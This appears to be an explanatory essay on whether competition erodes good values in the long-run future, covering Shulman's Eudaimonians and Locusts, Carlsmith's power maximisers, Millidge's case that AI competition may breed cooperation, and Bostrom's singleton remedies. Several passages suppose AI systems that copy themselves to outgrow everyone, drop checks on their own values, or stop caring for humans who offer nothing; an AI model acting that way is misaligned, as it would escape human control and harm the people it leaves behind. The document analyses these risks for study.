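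Writers on this question often use space colonisation as their test case, because the competition would be long and the stakes enormous. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists who spread from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next, using resources at each to launch "seeds" towards others. Colonists who use all their resources for launching reach the next empty oases first, so their descendants come to dominate the frontier. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes the possible result as a universe of agents whose main goal is to reproduce, because those that want resources for anything else have gradually lost out.

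Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the long-run future, argued in 2012 that agents with other aims would be at a negligible disadvantage. He imagined a race between Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and Locusts, who want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand at almost full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start creating happy lives.

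Shulman estimated how much this aim would slow them down. A self-copying probe would need an AI system, star charts and a library of technology, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create good lives later might add one part in a billion to that. Since engines, fuel, shielding and factory equipment would weigh far more than the data, the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, when the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind, which would matter less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

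Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light years are close enough to reach. Without this limit, even that disadvantage would eventually determine the outcome. By the replicator equation, a disadvantage of one part in a trillion takes about nine trillion generations to reduce a trait from 99% to 1%. Probes that stopped to reproduce every light year would have only ten billion generations.

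### How much delay is too much?

Shulman's figures are guesses, but simple geometry shows how wrong they could be without changing his conclusion. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart and each expands at a steady speed. If the Locusts can fly straight through Eudaimonian territory, the Eudaimonians can expand away from them for 10 light years divided by the Locusts' proportional speed advantage before the Locusts overtake them. If the Eudaimonians can keep them out, the Locusts have to go round, which takes much longer.

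| Locusts' advantage in speed | Extent of Eudaimonian territory if Locusts can cross it | Extent if Locusts must go round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 10 trillion light years | no practical limit |
| 1 part in a billion | 10 billion light years | no practical limit |
| 0.1% | 10,000 light years | no practical limit |
| 1% | 1,000 light years | about 4.6 million light years |

If both sides can reach about ten billion light years, Shulman's estimate could be a thousand times too low and the Eudaimonians would still get a substantial share. They could even be about 0.4% slower and still get one, if they could close their territory to Locusts. These figures leave out the expansion of space and any fighting over occupied stars.

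Hanson replied to Shulman that the plan could work if a civilisation began with a large share of the frontier. It would have to compete as hard as everyone else, and use an oasis for its own purposes only once that oasis had fallen too far behind the frontier to matter. This would take great foresight and self-control. Another reader answered that programming patience into a probe should be easier than finding a patient person.

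The aim must also last through billions of years in which the probes would do nothing but expand. A copying error that deleted the instruction to create happy lives would not slow a probe down, so selection would not maintain the instruction, just as it does not maintain the eyes of fish in dark caves. Shulman relies on accurate copying instead. Computers can compare several copies of the same data and correct the differences, which makes harmful changes many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. This protects the instruction from accidental changes, but not from a probe that redesigns itself.

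Shulman expects even successful Eudaimonians to waste a lot of resources on extra speed. They would do this as long as it gains them more than it uses up, and stop as the unclaimed territory runs out.

### Races everyone would stop, and rivals who would not

Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch runs together. The first is a negative-sum race, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Suppose two civilisations can each claim 50 galaxies, but each burns 20 to keep up with the other. Both would prefer a treaty that let each keep all 50. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, because everyone wants the race to stop and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

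A treaty does not help against a rival that wants the race itself. Carlsmith also calls such rivals locusts, although he came to regret the word during the talk and suggested "power maximiser" instead. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximiser would hesitate, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. The locust gives up nothing it values by racing, so the other side has nothing to offer it in return for slowing down. (A rival that wanted the most territory in the end, however long that took, might still bargain.)

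According to the table, a 1% advantage would confine the Eudaimonians to a tiny part of the reachable universe. Shulman's conclusion therefore requires that burning resources adds very little speed. The speed of light limits the gain, since a rival can be at most about 0.1% faster than a probe travelling at 99.9% of that speed. But a rival could also gain time by making shorter stops, and even a 0.1% advantage would be decisive if the rival could cross occupied territory.

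### Other ways strategy stealing can fail

Carlsmith lists several other disadvantages that an agent with good values might have:

- It may refuse to lie, steal or break promises when its rivals do not.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny, so copying it would do some of the harm the agent wants to prevent.
- It may have to protect fragile human bodies, which gives its enemies an easy target.
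- It may spend effort making sure that its successors share its values, while a rival doesn't mind what its successors value.
- Its values may be harder to persuade others to adopt.
- It may stop to reflect while a careless rival acts, even if the rival is making a mistake by its own standards.

A refusal to lie is not always a disadvantage. The theory of preference evolution shows that preferences others can see may attract partners or deter attacks. Carlsmith notes that strategy stealing comes from a tradition that judges actions by their consequences, so it suits an agent that will do anything for a good enough outcome better than one that won't.

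The problem of successors is more serious for Shulman's plan. Suppose agents redesign themselves repeatedly, and checking that each new version keeps the old values slows growth by 1% per generation. Agents that skip the check would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations. Their own aims would drift too, so competition would spread a willingness to let aims change rather than any particular aim.

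A comment on Carlsmith's talk adds that if some physical process, such as a collapse of the vacuum, could destroy everything, even an agent with few resources might be able to start it. Agents that wanted to prevent this would need to police every place where it could happen.

Carlsmith admits that his method makes failures easy to find, because he can choose the rival from all possible value systems. Some rivals will have scruples or weaknesses, and real competition may never produce one with exactly the right advantages. But he also thinks selection pushes agents towards valuing power for its own sake. If so, partial locusts could appear long before any agent that wants only to grow.

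### If defence is easier than attack

An agent that can defend its territory with few resources doesn't have to match its rivals in everything. The same comment on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and concludes that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith has often met people who are confident about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and their confidence surprises him because nobody has observed an interstellar war.

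Assadi offers a precedent from Earth. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most good land, but some on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them until ships improved. The expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies permanently, but only after tens of billions of years.

Defence also protects only what an agent already holds, so locusts could still take all the unclaimed galaxies. This is the milder of Bostrom's two kinds of defeat. The 20% estimate seems to leave it out, so the estimate is probably too low unless agents with good values claim most of the territory first.

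### Could competition produce kindness again?

In the strategy-stealing argument, agents already have values and must keep them while they compete. In a December 2025 talk, Beren Millidge argued that competition may create values worth having. Humans evolved affection, curiosity and a sense of fairness under harsh competition. If Alexander's argument were right, Millidge reasons, competition should have eliminated these traits instead of producing them.

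Millidge gives each of these basic drives a function. Affection and friendship benefit animals that will need one another's help later. Play and curiosity lead them to explore. Anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy discourages anyone from becoming too powerful to restrain. Societies then turn these drives into general ideas such as duty, charity and justice, which they can teach to each generation. Many mammals share the basic drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so Millidge thinks a population of AI systems might develop something similar.

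Millidge also sees less benefit in spare resources than Alexander, who counts them among the things that protect human values. Millidge says that when competition eases, traits drift, and most random changes produce nothing that anyone would value.

Bostrom's essay contains a reply to this kind of reasoning. Even if evolution produced beings able to ask where they came from on only 0.1% of planets with life, everyone who asked would live on one of those planets. Our existence therefore shows that competition can produce minds like ours, but it is little evidence of how often it does. Affection in other mammals is somewhat better evidence, but they share much of our ancestry. They also raise young, as we do, and AI systems that copy themselves would not.

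Millidge also points to the variety of plankton, which frequency-dependent selection helps to maintain. But many types of agent could coexist without any of them being kind.

### Do AI agents meet Millidge's conditions?

Millidge names conditions that cooperative values need in order to arise, and it is doubtful whether AI systems would meet all of them.

**Roughly equal power.** An agent that can overrule everyone else has little reason to cooperate. Millidge points out that the strongest agent may still be weaker than the others combined, so they can restrain it if they act together. AI systems may end this balance because a successful one can buy more computers and run more copies of itself. If an agent with a tenth of all resources grows by 5% a year and the rest by 3%, it will own more than the others combined after about 114 years, so they would have to act together before then to restrain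 it.

People want many different things, so they can usually find something to trade. Millidge notes that an AI system that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers would have less to offer each other. They could still trade electricity for computing time while both were growing, but once every piece of metal had an owner, each extra paperclip would leave less metal for staplers.

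AI systems could keep complete records and expect to deal with each other for a very long time, both of which favour cooperation. But a program can reappear under a new name, and its old record is useless if nobody recognises it. Memory alone isn't enough either. In the donation game between language models, all the agents could see their partners' past behaviour, but only some populations became more generous.

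**Communication and detection of cheating.** Millidge suggests that AI systems might exchange internal states directly instead of using words, and might read one another's code and thoughts, which could make deception almost impossible. Assadi doubts that technology will clearly favour openness, and describes a 2015 contest in which entrants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads that appeared harmless but secretly cheated. The winning program could classify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Large neural networks may be even harder to inspect than a short program. Millidge thinks that if deception became impossible, some human values would disappear because there would be no cheating for them to prevent.

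**Limited computation.** People follow rules such as "do not steal" because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. An agent that could calculate exactly when stealing would benefit it would not need the rule. It might cooperate nearly all the time, but Millidge says it would not have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean. Faster computers would not necessarily make such calculations possible, since an agent's rivals would also become more complicated and harder to predict.

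AI systems seem likely to meet the conditions on memory and communication. It is much less certain that they will meet the conditions of equal power and limited computation, which matter most to anyone who is weak.

### Agents with nothing to offer

Millidge's argument explains why agents would help those who can help or harm them. Care for its own sake also extends to people who are dying, animals, and strangers who will never return the favour. Competition could preserve this wider care as a by-product if helping everyone were simpler than deciding whom to help.

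Suppose an agent meets 100 strangers. Helping one uses 1 unit of resources, and 90 of them would later give back 3 units each. An agent that helps everyone uses 100 units and receives 270, for a gain of 170. An agent that helps only the 90 gains 180, minus whatever it uses to check who they are. If checking uses more than 0.1 units per stranger, the agent does better by helping everyone, and the other ten benefit. If AI lets it check strangers using almost no resources, it does better by helping only the 90, so the other ten get no help.

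Biological humans may be among the ten if AI systems do all useful work better. Carlsmith doubts that the rewards of cooperation would extend to the weak. Millidge's suggestions only partly address this risk. He proposes creating as many AI systems as possible with decent, overlapping values, so that they could combine against a dangerous one, and connecting human brains to computers so that people could take part in the AI economy. Connected people might have something to offer, but everyone else would depend on AI systems that cared about them without getting anything in return. Millidge's theory gives little reason to expect competition to preserve such systems.

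Consciousness might survive competition better than kindness if it is a by-product of intelligence. Carlsmith notes that locusts would still need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems. Nobody knows whether consciousness is such a by-product, and the locusts' experience might not be pleasant.

Millidge also imagines AI systems cooperating so closely that they merge into larger minds, as single cells once formed animals. Parts of such a mind might start to multiply for their own benefit, as cancer cells do, so the mind would need defences against its own parts. If merging continued until one mind remained, competition would end, but so would the balance of power that Millidge's argument depends on.

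### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers two ways of protecting eudaemonic agents. The first is to prevent fitness-maximisers from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop accidental mutations, and engineers could encrypt a machine's control system so that almost any random change would destroy it. But agents also change when they learn, grow, or combine parts in new ways, and preventing all such changes might require a society where nobody could experiment. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no ethical way to exclude them. He concludes that prevention can play only a supporting role.

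The other remedy is to change which traits help agents prosper. Laws and institutions already affect this, so a society could tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise minds that keep their own consciousness and interests. Bostrom prefers this to a ban because agents could still outsource where it was most productive. Fitness-maximisers could also remain, as long as they did not take over the resources that eudaemonic agents lived on, and robots without feelings might even make everyone else richer.

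For example, suppose eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximisers each own half of a society's wealth, and the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 2% a year while the fitness-maximisers' grows by 5%. A yearly tax of about 1.4% on the fitness-maximisers' wealth, paid to the eudaemonic agents, would keep the shares equal. Total wealth would grow by 3.5% a year.

Agents who value a eudaemonic future could in principle fund it without a tax. Bostrom doubts that they would contribute enough. Each might leave the funding to the others, as in any public goods problem. Their values could also change over time, and more productive rivals might rob them or influence the law in their own favour.

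He also argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could sustain such a policy. Suppose the society in the example has a neighbour that contains only fitness-maximisers and grows by 5% a year. The society's wealth relative to its neighbour's then halves about every 48 years. Selection now acts between societies instead of within them, but a singleton has no neighbours to outgrow it. A singleton could be a democratic world government, an alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or a widely shared moral code that included its own enforcement.

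Bostrom does not think eudaemonic agents would necessarily die out without a singleton. If war broke out, eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximisers might form shifting alliances with each other instead of fighting as two opposing sides. Advanced agents might also be able to make permanent, verifiable promises, which could let some eudaemonic agents bargain for a permanent place in the coalition that eventually won. But that coalition would itself be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom would rather establish one without the war.

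### Competing states and their citizens

States already face a version of this problem when they decide how much to spend on their citizens instead of on weapons or growth. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe at the July 2025 workshop and argued that technological competition can sometimes push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. MacInnes also drew parallels with past episodes.

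Liam Patell responded at the same workshop with an argument from evolutionary game theory. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Patell argued that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare. This is compatible with MacInnes's position, which describes what competition sometimes does, not what it must always do. Even if such an equilibrium exists, states may not reach it.

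If each state will protect its citizens only while all its rivals do the same, two states might keep this up more easily than many, because reciprocity is easier in pairs than in large groups. However, spite and extortion also work best in a population of two, so two states that cared mainly about staying ahead of each other might treat their citizens worse than ten would.

Competition between states can also favour institutions that people find useful. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argued that the sovereign territorial state prevailed over other kinds of organisation partly because it was better at preventing free riding and keeping its commitments. It also standardised coins, weights and measures, which helped the economy and increased the state's ability to wage war. Some of these changes benefited citizens, but they lasted because they made the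 state stronger.

Carlsmith warns against expecting that link to continue. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but that record covers only a small sample of the political systems that advanced technology might allow. Governments that rely on AI systems for work and defence may need healthy, educated or loyal citizens much less.

### Will humanity choose its future?

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land. They therefore tended to win conflicts over land, and hunter-gatherers had to move, take up farming or die.

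According to Assadi, humanity could avoid an evolutionary future through a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, it is at least as likely as their absence. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of existing, assuming the others don't, must therefore accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. With 80% for each, the minimum is 0.8%. Assadi does not endorse particular numbers, and the true probability could be higher because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

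Opinions differ on whether such a government will ever exist. Wendt (2003) argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that increasingly destructive war and people's struggle for recognition will eventually produce one. Assadi is more cautious. Political units have grown larger over history, but none has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time left for life on Earth.

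Bostrom acknowledges that trying to create one could make a permanent global tyranny more likely. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its leaders would have no outside example of a better way to live. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, if a private company's AI project grew into a world government, rule by one person would be either likely or a major risk.

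Carlsmith compares preventing dangerous competitors to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Authorities might suppress new ideas and harmless ways of life along with the locusts, or enforce the wrong values permanently. He still thinks the best futures will probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least from locust-like values.

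A narrower form of control might be enough. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who prevented overfishing in the 1970s without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places and could watch for cheats. Rival powers might someday also enforce agreements without an outside authority, by jointly building machines to carry them out, if each could be sure the other had not tampered with the design. Assadi suggests that such cooperation may be more promising than a world government.
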